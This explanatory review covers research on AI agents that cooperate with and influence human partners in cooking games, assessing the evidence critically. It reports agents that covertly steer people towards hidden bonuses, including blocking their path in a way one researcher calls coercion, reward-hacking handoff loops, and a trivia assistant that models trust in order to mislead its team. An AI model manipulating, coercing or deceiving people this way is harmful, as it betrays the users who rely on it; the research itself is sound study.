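$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\Big[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

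where $D$ is the set of recordings and $y$ is the target from the previous formula, the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The squared term makes $Q$ fit these targets. The rest is a penalty with weight $\alpha$. In each state, the logarithm is close to the value of whichever action looks best, and the last term is the average value of the actions people took. The penalty is therefore large when an action that nobody took looks much better than the recorded ones.

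Suppose a player can choose between two actions. People always took the one with an estimated value of 10, and the network wrongly gives the other a value of 30. The bracketed term is then $\log(e^{10} + e^{30}) - 10$, which is about 20. It would shrink to about 0.7 if the wrong value dropped to 10, so training pushes that value down strongly.

Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value in the recorded states is very likely to be no higher than its true value. The estimate for an individual action can still be too high. They also reported that on several datasets collected from humans, conservative Q-learning was the only method they tested that beat behaviour cloning. The proof assumes that the world behaves as it did in the recordings, but a new person may behave differently. The agent's own choices can also lead to states that the recorded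 players seldom reached.

A penalty that is too strong makes useful actions look worse than they are. This could be a particular problem for an agent that has to recognise the value of something people seldom did, like leaving a plate for a partner. Kim and Oh (2026) address this underestimation in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by learning from several consecutive recorded steps at a time. They report clear gains on D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks.

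### Passing the plate

For the plate-passing experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps between two people in each of two kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. People usually choose sensible jobs in such a simple game, so the recordings contained few of the poor decisions that the agent was supposed to learn to correct. The researchers therefore added five games in which one player earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients to the counters, without the partner knowing. Cooperation broke down in new ways, which gave the agent a wider range of human reactions to learn from.

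The 25 games contain 30,000 time steps per kitchen. The 2019 self-play agent produced that much data in two and a half training cycles.

The recorded players had played under different rules from those the agent would face, so the researchers relabelled the rewards. Each recorded step contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. They replaced only the reward, using what the new rules would have given for the same event. For example, if a player's partner had delivered a soup for 20 points, the step now carried 40. They also removed the extra reward for moving ingredients. One set of recordings can therefore serve for any scoring rule that a program can calculate from them. However, relabelling cannot add events that never happened. If nobody had delivered a soup made only of tomatoes, no step would have carried the tomato bonus.

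The researchers tested the agents under the normal rules and two modified versions of them. In Asymmetric Advantages (Human Deliver), a soup was worth double if the human delivered it, and in Forced Coordination (Tomato Bonus), a soup was worth double if it contained only tomatoes. The researchers did not tell the human players about either bonus.

Ten people took part, and the researchers collected 30 games of 400 steps for each kitchen and method. They compared the offline agent with two clones, one trained on all the recordings and one trained on the ten highest-scoring games. Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game* also mentions an agent that learned by self-play without human data.

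The offline agent outscored both clones under every set of rules, and its lead was larger when the person did not know about a bonus. According to Science News, it averaged about 220 points in the Human Deliver game, roughly 50% more than the best of the other methods, and about 165 in the Tomato Bonus game, roughly double the next best score.

The researchers illustrate the agent's tactic with one game from Asymmetric Advantages. The person is carrying an onion when the agent puts a plate on a counter nearby and leaves to collect ingredients for the next soup. The person drops the onion, picks up the plate and serves the soup. Science News reports that the researchers found no recording of one player passing another a plate like this. The recordings did include players putting plates down and players picking them up, so the agent could have combined the two.

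The scores alone do not show how often this happened. If the person makes $h$ deliveries and the agent makes $g$, the team's score in the Human Deliver game is $40h + 20g$. A total of 220 could come from eleven deliveries by the agent and none by the person, or from three by the agent and four by the person. Likewise, 165 points is about four tomato soups or eight soups with onions. Counting the soups by who delivered them and what they contained would show how much of the lead came from influence and how much from better cooking.

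Passing plates may also help apart from the bonus. In the illustrated game, the person was better placed to deliver soups, so letting them do it saved time. The agent also led under the normal rules, where it had no hidden bonus to pursue, which suggests that some of its advantage came from dividing the work better.

It is also unclear how much the relabelled rewards contributed. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that on many benchmark datasets, offline reinforcement learning produced good policies even when every reward label was zero or had the wrong sign. A high score under a new rule therefore doesn't prove that the agent learned from that rule. To check, researchers could train another agent on the same recordings with the original rewards and test it in the Human Deliver game. If people delivered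 just as many soups with that agent, the relabelled bonus would not explain the tactic.

### Blocking the onions

Placing a plate within reach helps a person who is about to serve, and the agent loses little if they ignore it. Blocking someone's path requires better timing. While the agent stands in front of the onions, it isn't cooking, so it wastes time if its partner was going for tomatoes anyway. The agent therefore has to infer what the person plans to do.

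Hong and colleagues adapted LILI's idea for this purpose. An encoder $f$ reads a short history $h$ of the game and outputs a distribution over the latent strategy $z$, and a decoder $d$ uses $z$ to predict what will happen next. Together they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log d(s' \mid s, a, z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(z \mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)\big]$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the next state. The second penalizes estimates that are far from $p_0$, the encoder's estimate from the previous time step, on the assumption that people usually keep to a plan for more than one step.

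The researchers simplified this approach for the cooking game. Knowing a partner's plan helps the agent predict little about the next state except where the partner will move, so the decoder predicts only the partner's next action. The encoder summarises the last four states in eight numbers. The agent then learns a Q-function $Q(s,a,z)$ by conservative Q-learning as before, with the estimate of $z$ as an extra input.

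Four time steps can show which way a person is walking, but not whether that person has repeatedly given way or always refused earlier in the game. The "latent strategy" in this experiment may therefore be little more than the person's current destination. That could be enough for an agent to block people on their way to the onions and stop when they turn round, but the agent could not keep track of how a particular person responds to being blocked.

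The researchers recorded 20 new games in each of two kitchens where the cooks can get in each other's way: a version of Asymmetric Advantages without separate areas, and Counter Circuit. One player knew that soups made only of tomatoes were worth double, while the other knew only that they were missing some information. This encouraged the informed player to try different ways of influencing the partner. The recordings therefore contained reasonably successful tactics, and the researchers tested whether the agent would learn when to use them.

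This set-up may have made blocking look more effective than it is, because players who know that their partner has extra information have a reason to treat a blocked path as a hint. Players who don't know this may think that the agent is just in the way.

The same ten people as before tested four agents, again with 30 games for each kitchen and method.

| Agent | What it used to choose an action | Result with people |
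|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Current state | Far below the two agents with a history |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Current state | Far below the two agents with a history |
| With memory | Recent states | Second best |
| With latent strategy | Current state and the encoder's estimate of $z$ | Best |

The two agents with a history had the same information about the partner, but only the best one had an encoder trained to predict the person's actions. Hong and colleagues suggest that a network learns more easily when one part learns about the person and another learns how to respond. This is plausible with so little recorded play, because every recorded step shows what the person did next, while most steps carry no reward. Science News reports an average improvement of roughly 50% from inferring the partner's strategy.

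In the researchers' example game, the agent stands between the person and the onions while the person seems to be heading there. When the person turns towards the tomatoes, the agent goes back to its own work. Science News describes the agent as repeatedly blocking the onions until people left them alone. Micah Carroll, who led the 2019 study, told the magazine that this tactic could be seen as a form of coercion.

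### Did people change what they did?

Stefanos Nikolaidis, a roboticist at the University of Southern California who was not involved in the study, told Science News that he wished the researchers had better documented the behaviour in the training data and exactly how their method changed what people did. Those details matter because the study's main claim is about human behaviour, but its main evidence is team scores and a few illustrated games.

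One way to separate influence from good cooking would be to pair the agent with a scripted partner that only goes for onions. No tactic could turn this partner towards tomatoes, so the agent's score with it would give an idea of what the agent earns without influence. Any extra points the agent earns with people might come from influence.

People would differ from such a script in other ways, though. Someone who doesn't care which ingredient to use will sometimes make tomato soup without encouragement, and the team will get the bonus. People may also move at a different speed, use another pot or pass more items. A better comparison would pair the same people with an agent that cooks equally well but never blocks them. If they picked up just as many tomatoes, blocking had little effect.

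A higher score in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100 could also be a sign that the person gradually adopted a better routine, but scores would probably rise anyway because every game begins with an empty kitchen. At the start, the cooks have to fill a pot and wait for the soup before they can serve it and score. By the last 100 steps, there may already be a soup on the stove and ingredients on the counter.

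This alone could produce a sizeable rise. Suppose a team delivers its first soup at step 45 and another every 25 steps after that, with neither player changing how they play. It delivers three soups in the first 100 steps (at 45, 70 and 95) and four in the last 100 (at 320, 345, 370 and 395). The score rises by a third without any influence or learning.

| Steps | Deliveries in the example |
|---|---|
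| 1–100 | 3 |
| 101–200 | 4 |
| 301–400 | 4 |

Comparing the last 100 steps with the second 100 instead would remove most of this effect, and in the example it would leave no rise.

The clones' games would also be a useful comparison. The clones started in the same empty kitchen, so their scores should rise too. Subtracting their rise from the learned agent's would not fully correct for the slow start, because a fast team loses more deliveries to it than a slow team does. But if the clones' scores rose by the same proportion as the learned agent's, the agent's increase would be weak evidence that its tactics had changed people's behavior.

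People also get better with practice, whoever their partner is. The human pairs that McDonald and Gonzalez studied improved without an agent steering them, which the researchers attribute to the players gradually working out a shared strategy. In a later cooking study, *CooT* (2025), participants first played a warm-up game that did not count. A warm-up gives people time to learn the controls, but the next game still starts with an empty kitchen.

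The ten participants also played repeatedly. There were thirty games per kitchen and method, an average of three per person, and the same people returned for the blocking experiment. Someone who had discovered by then that tomatoes or their own deliveries earned extra points could have used that knowledge with any agent. If the score was visible during play, one doubled delivery would have been enough to reveal the bonus. With so few people, the order in which they met the agents could also have affected the averages.

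The most direct evidence would be how often people took a tomato when neither path was blocked, counted early and late in the game. Researchers could then replace the agent with one that never blocks anyone. A person whose plan had changed would keep going for the tomatoes, at least for a while, whereas someone who had only been walking around an obstacle would probably return to the onions.

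## Training agents with partners who adapt (2025–2026)

The 2023 agent learned from recordings, so during training it never saw how a partner would respond to its own tactics. Some newer agents train with simulated partners that change their behaviour during play.

One way to build such a partner is to give it a memory. Its network stays fixed, but its next move depends on what has happened so far. Let $h_t$ be the record of play up to step $t$. The highest return the agent can expect from that point on is

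$$V(s_t, h_t) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}, h_{t+1})\big]$$

The agent's action $a$ changes both the kitchen's next state, $s_{t+1}$, and the interaction history, $h_{t+1}$, which affects the partner's later moves. An action that earns no immediate reward can still be worth taking if the partner will remember it. The behavior-cloned partners used in 2019 had no memory of earlier interactions.

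Another way is to keep updating the partner's network while the agent learns. The pair may then develop a convention that other partners don't share. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) tried this in nine separate training runs in a kitchen with three recipes. The agents always succeeded with the partner they had trained with, but only 18.75% of the time with partners from other runs. Some pairs failed even though both agents had settled on the same recipe, so their habits must have differed in other ways.

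### Three levels of partners

NestRL is a training method meant to expose an agent to adaptive partners without letting private conventions develop. In its kitchen, a divider separates the two cooks, and each of the three salads needs one ingredient from each side. The cooks chop their ingredients and put them on a shared plate, and the cook on the right delivers the salad. They have to agree on a salad without talking, because some pairs of ingredients, such as lettuce and carrot, don't make one. An episode lasts 40 time steps, and a round consists of five episodes with the same partner.

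Level 0 consists of three scripted cooks, each of which always makes the same salad and ignores its partner. Level-1 agents train with all three. They don't know at the start of a round which cook they have, so they learn to watch and adjust. The researchers then freeze ten level-1 agents and train the final, level-2 agent with them. The level-1 and level-2 agents all have networks with a memory that summarises the round so far.

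The method approximates a mathematical framework in which an agent is uncertain about both the world and its partner. The level-2 agent's uncertainty covers $S \times M_1$, where $S$ is the set of possible kitchen states and $M_1$ is the set of possible level-1 partners, including their beliefs. Exact calculations over this set are not feasible, so the agent relies on its network's memory instead. Biswas and colleagues describe the result as second-order reasoning, in which the agent reasons about how its partner reasons about it. However, training rewards only progress with the salads, so the agent may have learned a good rule for leading without representing its partner's beliefs.

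### Why the levels train in stages

Freezing each level before training the next prevents two agents from inventing a signal together. Biswas and colleagues prove this for arbitrary signals, which have nothing to do with the task and work only with partners who share them. The scripted cooks use no such signals, so an agent that plays as well as possible with all of them cannot depend on one. The same argument then applies to the agents trained at each later level.

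The proof assumes that a single policy can perform optimally with every partner in the set, and that training finds such a policy. In practice, the level-2 agent succeeded in 82% of episodes with new level-1 partners, so the proof describes an ideal case. It also covers only conventions that fail with every other way of playing, so an agent could still develop habits that work with some new partners but not others.

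The experiments support the argument. When agents trained in stages moved from familiar to unfamiliar partners, their success rate fell by between 4.9 and 27.7 percentage points, compared with 81.25 points for the jointly trained agents. But the comparison is uneven, because the jointly trained agents' unfamiliar partners had private conventions of their own, while the staged agents were tested with level-1 partners produced in the same way as the ones they had practised with.

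In 2022, Loftin and Oliehoek proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in repeated coordination games, which is another reason to restrict the kind of partner. NestRL assumes that the partner reasons one level less deeply than the agent, an assumption that makes the problem manageable but may not fit every person.

### One cook leads and the other follows

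Level-1 agents learned to wait for the scripted cook, and in 85.5% of episodes they committed to a salad after it did. Waiting works well with a cook that never changes its choice, but two agents that wait for each other can use up the 40 steps without serving anything. When Biswas and colleagues paired a level-1 agent with new level-1 partners, the pairs succeeded only 63% of the time.

The level-2 agent learned to commit to a salad before its partner, which it did in 79.6% of episodes. When it led, the partner's first ingredient belonged to the same salad 84% of the time. The agent learned to lead because its training partners had learned to follow, so leading earned it more.

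The researchers also used the staged training with the network designs of five earlier methods, including LILI, the method from the air hockey experiment, and all five did better with new level-1 partners. Success rates ranged from 35% to 56% for the networks trained only with the scripted cooks, and from 68% to 92% for those trained with level-1 agents. LILI's success rate rose from 44% to 68%.

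Part of this gain may come from the choice of test partners. The researchers selected the training and test sets so that level-1 agents from one set did poorly with those from the other. An agent trained only with scripted cooks is a level-1 agent, so this choice probably made the older training look worse.

A harder kitchen had six salads and partners that could each make only two of them. The agent could not simply lead, because the partner might be unable to follow. It learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it while watching the partner. The partner fetched a suitable ingredient after a median of 12 steps if it could use the one the agent held, and 29 steps if it could not. In 61% of episodes where its first choice was wrong, the agent switched to an ingredient the partner could use, but only 21% of these switches led to a delivery. Overall, the agent succeeded 77% of the time, compared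 with 28% to 41% for agents trained only with scripted cooks.

### A language model in the same kitchen

Biswas and colleagues also tested a cook based on GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI language model that had not been trained with any of these partners. They used ProAgent, an existing design in which the model predicts its partner's intentions and then plans its own next jobs. The model received a map of the kitchen made of text characters, the recipes, a list of what each cook was holding, and a summary of earlier episodes in the round. It chose jobs such as "chop" or "deliver", and a separate program carried them out using the shortest path.

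| Partner | GPT-6.1 Sol cook | NestRL agent |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, can make every salad | 89% | 82% |
| Adaptive, can make two of six salads | 33% | 77% |

The language-model cook did well when it could pick any salad and let the partner follow, but it usually ran out of time when it had to find out what the partner could make. It improved from 16% in the first episode of a round to 46% in the fifth, so it was learning about its partner, but slowly.

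These figures don't compare the two on equal terms. The NestRL agent had to control every step, while a program handled movement for the language model. When the researchers had language models choose individual movements, the models often failed even at jobs that needed only one cook. The NestRL agent, however, had practised with partners much like the ones in the test.

### NestRL with 25 people

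Biswas and colleagues recruited 25 people through Prolific for the human study. Each played two rounds with the NestRL agent and two with an agent trained by PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its training partner. People delivered the salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE ($p=.024$). They felt less rushed with NestRL and rated it more adaptive, at 4.42 out of 7 compared with 2.56 for PACE.

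When people played with NestRL, deliveries became more frequent over the five episodes of a round, while with PACE they stayed about level. The difference between the trends was significant ($p=.008$). The researchers attribute the rise to the agent adapting to the person, but it could equally mean that people learned to follow the agent, as the simulated partners did. The researchers did not report whether the person or the agent committed first, or how often people followed the agent's choice.

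The instructions may have encouraged people to follow the agent. Before the trial rounds, participants read that their partner might prefer different recipes, and they earned a bonus only for rounds in which all five episodes succeeded. This gave them a good reason to watch what the agent picked up. They also had no personal stake in which salad they made, so they lost little by giving way. Biswas and colleagues plan to study people with hidden goals or private information in later work.

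The final, level-2 agent had trained only with partners that adapt, so a stubborn person would be a different test. In a foraging game where two players had to collect the same item together, the agent still succeeded 94% of the time with scripted partners that never changed their target, which shows that it could follow in that game despite its tendency to lead.

### Rewarding a useful response

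NestRL's agent learned to lead because leading earned more reward, whereas *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) rewards influence directly. Its method, Influence-Based Team Steering, is for kitchens where several cooks must each do their part before anyone scores. In one kitchen, Pipeline, the cooks pass onions along a chain to reach the pot. An agent that makes the first pass gets no reward unless the others complete the chain, so agents rarely discover the routine through ordinary training. With three cooks, a standard method scored 68% less than a simple hand-written passing routine.

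In the first stage, the researchers train five teams and give each cook a bonus for making a teammate's useful response more likely. At each step, the method selects a target action $a_t^*$, the one expected to change the kitchen most, as measured by where the cooks and objects are and who is holding what. It then checks whether teammate $j$ takes this action within the next four steps, and sets $y_j = 1$ if so. The bonus for cook $i$ is

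$$r_{i,t}^{\text{inf}} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max\Big(q_{i\to j}(y_j = 1 \mid o_t, a_t^i) - \omega_j(y_j = 1 \mid o_t),\ 0\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of cooks and $o_t$ is what they all observe. Two small networks make the predictions. The network $\omega_j$ estimates the chance of the response from the observations alone, while $q_{i\to j}$ also knows what cook $i$ has just done. Suppose putting down an onion raises the estimate for one teammate from 0.30 to 0.45 and lowers it for another from 0.20 to 0.10. The drop counts as zero, so the bonus is $(0.15 + 0)/2 = 0.075$.

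The four-step window gives teammates time to walk over and respond. The average score in three-cook Pipeline was lower with a one-step window than with four steps. It was also lower with a seven-step window, perhaps because many responses in a long window would have happened anyway.

The "useful" target action here is the one that changes the kitchen most, whether or not it helps make soup, so the bonus can reward influence that does nothing for the team. Training adds this bonus to the ordinary game reward, so the cooks still have a reason to deliver soups. It also adds a small bonus for varied behaviour, like the one in Maximum Entropy Population training (MEP).

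The influence bonus does not always help. In three kitchens with more open layouts and three cooks, plain self-play scored higher than either of the two methods the researchers combined with the bonus, perhaps because a cook who can make soup alone has little to gain from prompting others.

### Steering play towards a better team

The second stage trains a network to recognise the five teams. The network reads the last 20 steps of play, including each cook's position, direction, held object and action. It outputs a list of numbers $c_t$ that summarises how the group is working together, and a probability $p_t(m)$ for each team $m$ that indicates how much recent play resembles that team's.

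In the third stage, the researchers score each of the five teams and rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. If $S(m)$ is the rescaled score of team $m$, the estimated quality of recent play $h_t$ is

$$Q(h_t) = \sum_{m=1}^{5} p_t(m)\,S(m)$$

A new agent then trains with frozen members of these teams. It receives the game reward plus half of a steering bonus,

$$r_t^{\text{steer}} = \max\big(Q(h_{t+10}) - Q(h_t),\ 0\big)$$

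so it earns more if play looks more like a high-scoring team ten steps later. For example, suppose recent play resembles a weak team with a score of 0.4 (probability 0.8) and a strong team with a score of 1 (probability 0.2). Its estimated quality is $0.32 + 0.20 = 0.52$. If the probabilities change to 0.3 and 0.7 over the next ten steps, the quality rises to 0.82 and the bonus is 0.30. The agent receives half of this, or 0.15 points.

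The agent gets no penalty when quality falls, so in principle it could let play get worse and then collect the bonus for restoring it. But the bonus is small compared with the 20 points for a delivery, so this is a poor strategy once the agent can make soup reliably.

Earning the bonus also doesn't mean that the agent steered its partners. The recognition network takes the agent's moves as input as well as its partners', so the agent can raise $Q$ by acting more like a member of a strong team while its partners behave as before. The training partners are frozen, so any change in their behavior is a response to the situation in the kitchen rather than new learning.

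The researchers train a separate agent for each position in the team, then train one network to copy them all. When it plays with people, this network uses $c_t$ to choose its actions but no longer receives a bonus or learns.

### The handoff bonus that backfired

Since Pipeline depends on passing objects, rewarding every handoff might be simpler. Sheng and Paleja tried this in simulation, adding a bonus whenever one cook dropped an item and another picked it up soon afterwards. They compared this method with ordinary training and with training that used the influence bonus, running each 12 times.

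| Kitchen with three cooks | Ordinary training | With influence bonus | With handoff bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 105.1 | 155.5 | 48.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 176.7 | 195.6 | 107.7 |

The handoff bonus roughly halved the average score in Pipeline. The researchers explain that in some runs the cooks could get stuck passing items back and forth for the bonus without making progress, while in others they largely ignored the bonus. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation in Pipeline of 47.7 points, about as large as the average.

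The count of useful handoffs in *Who is Helping Whom?* leaves out pointless exchanges, such as two cooks passing an onion back and forth. If every handoff earned 1 point and the cooks could make one every four steps, they would collect 100 points in a 400-step game without cooking anything, as much as they would get for delivering five soups.

The influence formula partly protects against such loops. If a cook almost always hands the onion back in a given situation, $\omega_j$ already predicts the teammate's response from the situation alone. Knowing the cook's action adds almost nothing, so the two predictions barely differ and the influence bonus is close to zero. A useful routine also loses its bonus once it becomes predictable, but it keeps earning points for soup.

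### Teams of two people and one agent

Sheng and Paleja tested their agent with 30 people. Ten each played alone with an agent, and the other 20 formed ten teams of two people and one agent. Each person or team played nine games, one with each of three agents in each of three kitchens. The three-player teams produced 90 recorded games, which the researchers describe as the first such collection for Overcooked. Players could not speak, and the game waited for everyone to choose an action before moving on, so the agent had no speed advantage.

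The researchers compared their agent with MEP and GAMMA in every kitchen and for both team sizes, and reported significant differences in four of the 12 comparisons. In Pipeline with one person, their agent averaged 251.4 points, compared with 217.0 for MEP ($p=.039$) and 173.7 for GAMMA ($p=.0039$). In Forced Coordination with two people, it averaged 479.1, compared with 435.1 for MEP and 423.0 for GAMMA ($p=.035$ for both). These scores may look high beside those of earlier studies because the game also gave 3 points for each onion put in a pot and 5 for each soup taken out.

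The Pipeline result is unusually clear for a test with only ten pairs of scores. If the test was two-sided, .0039 is the lowest p-value it could produce after correction for multiple comparisons, which would mean that all ten people scored higher with the new agent than with GAMMA.

The study measured only scores and ratings, so the agent's lead may come from better cooking rather than a change in how people worked. The influence bonus also helped produce stronger practice teams, which could improve the final agent without any steering.

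Sheng and Paleja warn that steering may disrupt coordination between people or encourage patterns that are efficient but unwelcome to some of them. Two people may already be developing a routine that suits them both, and an agent could interrupt it by pushing them to play like one of its five practice teams. A higher score wouldn't show whether the players minded. In the questionnaires, people trusted their human teammates more than the agents.

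### Agents that adjust themselves

An agent can adapt to changes in its partner without trying to cause them. *CooT* trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to work out what would suit its current partner. The training data come from 36 pairs of agents. In each pair, one agent has a hidden preference, as in Yu and colleagues' hidden-utility self-play (HSP), and the other has learned to respond to it.

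The network receives a record of several games $C$ between one such pair, along with a separately chosen kitchen state $s$. It has to predict the action $\hat a$ that the responding agent would take there, and training minimises

$$-\log p(\hat a \mid s, C)$$

The state does not continue the recorded games, so the network can't succeed just by copying the last few moves. It has to use the record to infer what kind of partner it has. During play, it starts with an empty record and adds each finished episode, keeping only the last five. A longer record made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to outdated information about the partner.

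To test how quickly CooT could adjust, the researchers switched its partner without warning, for example from one that disliked standing still to one that liked it. CooT reached its usual score with the new partner within one to six episodes. Its network stayed fixed throughout, and only the record changed.

In the human study, 36 people played in Coordination Ring, eight rounds in a row with each of four agents. CooT averaged 63.5 points, ahead of MEP at 53.0, an agent that imitated the recorded responses at 51.0, and HSP at 40.5. Eighteen participants chose CooT as the best partner, and eight chose MEP. Adaptivity ratings were much closer, at 3.1 for CooT and 2.9 for MEP. People may have preferred CooT partly because it scored more.

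CooT's training examples show how to respond to a partner's preference and contain no reward for changing it. CooT may still influence people, since any cook who moves predictably is easier to work with, but the training method does not particularly encourage such influence.

### Estimating how far a partner thinks ahead

Some language-model cooks try to predict a partner by estimating how deeply it reasons about them. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) built cooks with three fixed depths of reasoning. A depth-0 cook ignores what its partner may be thinking. A depth-1 cook assumes its partner is at depth 0 and responds to the move it expects. A depth-2 cook assumes its partner is at depth 1.

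Thinking further ahead does not always help. When two depth-1 cooks meet in a narrow passage, each expects the other to keep going, so both may step aside in the same direction. In a symmetrical version of Cramped Room, pairs whose depths differed by one took between 44 and 51 steps on average to deliver a soup. Other pairs took between 84 and 100, where 100 means failure.

The adaptive cook in this study therefore tries to work out its partner's depth. It uses three imaginary partners, one for each depth, to predict the real partner's next move. In one version, called Hedge, each imaginary partner starts with a weight of 1, and each wrong prediction multiplies that weight by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The cook picks one prediction at random, favoring those with higher weights, and chooses its own action to fit. With partners of fixed depth, this version took 46 to 58 steps on average to deliver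 a soup.

In an example from the study, two cooks approach the pot at the same time. If the partner keeps walking, the adaptive cook concludes that the partner is probably at depth 0 and gives way. If the partner stops to make room, the adaptive cook concludes that the partner is at depth 1 and goes ahead. This is efficient, but only the considerate partner has to wait. A person who usually makes way for others might also end up waiting, even though the agent is only adjusting its own behaviour.

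Mu and colleagues did not test their cooks with people. In games with a mixture of other agents, the adaptive cook took about 48 or 49 steps, depending on the version, about the same as the 49 taken by an ordinary population-trained agent. Language-model cooks with a fixed depth took clearly longer, between 56 and 65 steps.

### Measuring the person or the score

None of these studies directly measured a change in what people did or planned.

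| Study | People | Measured with people | Evidence that a partner changed its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | 25 | Deliveries, their trend within a round, ratings | Simulated partners took up the agent's choice |
| Sheng and Paleja | 30 | Score, ratings | None from the games with people |
| *CooT* | 36 | Score, ratings, comments | None, the tests concern the agent's own adaptation |
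| Mu and colleagues | 0 | Nothing | None, the tests concern the agent's own adaptation |

The salad kitchen would be a good place to look for such a change, because a cook's first ingredient reveals the intended recipe. Researchers could count how often people begin an episode with the salad the agent chose last time, before the agent has picked up anything. They could then compare the result with play alongside an agent that always waits for the person to choose. Giving some participants a reason to prefer another salad would also show whether people give up their own preference to follow the agent.

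## Partners built to be selfish or harmful (2023–2026)

An agent can harm its partner without any hostile aim, as Yu and colleagues' agent did when it put onions in the partner's tomato soup. In three other experiments, the designers built one member of the group to be selfish or to work against the rest. The results can show what such a partner can do and whether anyone notices, but they are not evidence that cooperative training produces one.

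### A cook that never shares onions

In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) built a kitchen where two cooks scored separately, each earning 10 points per soup. The cooks worked on opposite sides, each with their own pot and onions. The left cook's onions were near the pot, while the right cook's were much further away. The left cook could save the right cook a long walk by putting an onion on a shared counter, the "cooperation bridge", but this left less time for the left cook's own soups.

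Each of the 300 participants played three one-minute rounds. In the first and third, they had the easy left side, and a bot on the right signalled for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the second, they moved to the right side, where half played with a bot that put onions on the bridge and half with a bot that cooked only for itself and never shared. The researchers programmed both bots instead of training them. The peer-reviewed version, *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), adds that participants did not know their partner was a computer.

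People who had received help shared roughly twice as many onions per soup in the third round as in the first ($p<.0001$). Those who had played with the selfish bot shared about as much as before ($p=.44$). Everyone had experienced the harder side by then, so that experience alone does not explain why the first group became more generous.

This evidence is too weak to conclude that selfish partners have no effect on people. Participants shared little to begin with, an average of between 0.14 and 0.24 onions per soup in the two groups the researchers recruited, so sharing could not fall very far. The researchers tested each half of the participants separately and did not report a direct comparison of how much the two halves changed. Participants also received a flat payment, so giving away an onion reduced their points but not their pay.

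The study doesn't show whether people recognised the bot as selfish. The bridge stayed empty and both scores were on the screen, but the researchers recorded only participants' behaviour. Some may have thought their partner was a poor player or hadn't noticed the bridge. Few may have suspected a bot, since people in *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) correctly identified AI teammates only 30.8% of the time.

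The bot's behaviour was at most mildly exploitative. It kept its own score up by leaving the person with longer walks, but the kitchen's layout made those walks necessary, and the bot took nothing the person already had.

### What the learning system inferred from people's sharing

Oliveira and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an agent could learn how generous people are by watching them. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. They had 2,958 short recordings, each running from when a person picked up an onion to when they put it in their own pot or, in only 476 cases, on the bridge.

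The method starts with a guess at the reward function and trains an agent to maximise it. It then compares how often people and the agent visit each state $s$, and changes the reward in proportion to the difference:

$$\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$$

Here $\mu_D(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ in the human recordings, and $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ is the number expected from the agent. If people put onions on the bridge more often than the agent does, states with an onion there become more rewarding, and the agent trains again.

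The researchers learned one reward function from 110 participants who identified as Latino and another from 190 who identified as White. Both functions assigned a high value to onions in the pot. The one learned from Latino participants, who had shared more in the first round, assigned a higher value to an onion on the bridge and to the other cook holding an onion. In a later test, the researchers converted these values by hand to a simple donation game. The "Latino" agent valued the other player's resources at 0.27 times its own, compared with 0.08 for the "White" agent, and donated more often.

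Part of this difference may come from gender rather than culture. The 2023 version reports that men shared about 10% more than women, and men made up 48% of the Latino participants but 22% of the White participants. The researchers still found a significant difference between the groups, but they trained the reward functions on recordings sorted only by ethnicity, so the learned values may partly reflect the mix of men and women.

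All the recordings came from the first round, before anyone had met the selfish bot, so the system inferred nothing about how people respond to selfishness. Adding third-round recordings would not have been enough to fix this, because the reward depends on 18 numbers describing the kitchen at that moment, such as where the cook is and whether the other cook has an onion, and not on whether the partner shared earlier. Such a reward function could capture an average level of generosity, but not a rule such as "help people who have helped you".

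### A trivia assistant that learns how trust changes

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) studied deliberate harm in a trivia game, not a cooking game. Twenty-five teams of three university students each played 25 rounds with an AI assistant. In every round, the students answered a question alone, then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the options by chat, and divided "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The game then revealed the correct answer, and the team scored the points it had given to members who had answered correctly.

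For the first 10 rounds, the assistant was helpful and gave the right answer 75% of the time. For the last 15, it tried to lower the team's score. The students knew they had to form an opinion of the assistant, but not that it would turn against them.

A wrong answer does more damage when people trust the assistant, but it also reduces their trust. If three people each give the assistant 30 of their 100 points, a wrong answer wastes 90 of the team's 300. If they then give it only 10 points each, the next wrong answer wastes 30. The assistant therefore used a model of how the students' trust would change to plan when to help and when to mislead them. When it gave a wrong answer, it sided with a strong player who had made the same mistake, which made its answer look reasonable.

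The researchers compared two models of trust. One followed a simple psychological theory in which trust rises with each success and falls with each failure. The other was a small neural network trained on how earlier players had divided their points. Teams scored less during the attack with either model, but the drop was statistically significant only with the neural network ($p<.01$, versus $p=.12$ for the simpler model). The paper's abstract describes both as effective, which overstates the result for the simpler model.

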